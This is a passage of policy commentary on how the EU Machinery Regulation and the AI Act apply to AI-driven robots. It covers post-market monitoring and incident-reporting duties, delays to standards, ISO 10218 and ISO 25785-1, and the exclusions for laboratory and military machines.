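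EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments under the two laws. A paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly lists the duties the Commission must carry over, including risk management, rules on training data, monitoring after the sale and reporting of serious incidents.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the move "so concerning" because AI increasingly performs safety functions whose failure could kill workers. The criticism is only partly justified. The same reform also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products to August 2028, and the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving machines start in January 2027. But the duties to monitor machines after the sale and report serious AI incidents are particularly important for robots that keep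 changing. If the Commission misses its deadline, those duties will apply to other products before they apply to machines.

#### Standards

Laws of this kind state the goal, and technical standards describe how to reach it. In April 2026 the European Commission's expert group heard that guidance on the AI requirements was still pending. Manufacturers had asked for more time, and the *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions* requested a delay of at least 24 months for the assessment of self-evolving safety systems. At the April meeting the Commission foresaw no delay to the rules on control systems and protection against software corruption. A European standard for those two sets of rules was due for publication in October 2026, three months before manufacturers would need it.

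ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its two parts cover the robot itself and the complete installation around it. The revision incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people and added cybersecurity requirements. ISO 25785-1, a separate standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, such as humanoids, was still in development in 2025. Until such a standard is available, each manufacturer has to make its own case that its humanoid can stop without hurting anyone.

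#### What the regulation leaves out

The Machinery Regulation does not apply to machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories. The exception makes sense for contained experiments, but laboratories are also where coding agents first began to rewrite the training of real robots.

It also excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes. If Kevin Warwick was right about competition between armies, they will be under strong pressure to remove human checks from machines that these rules do not cover.
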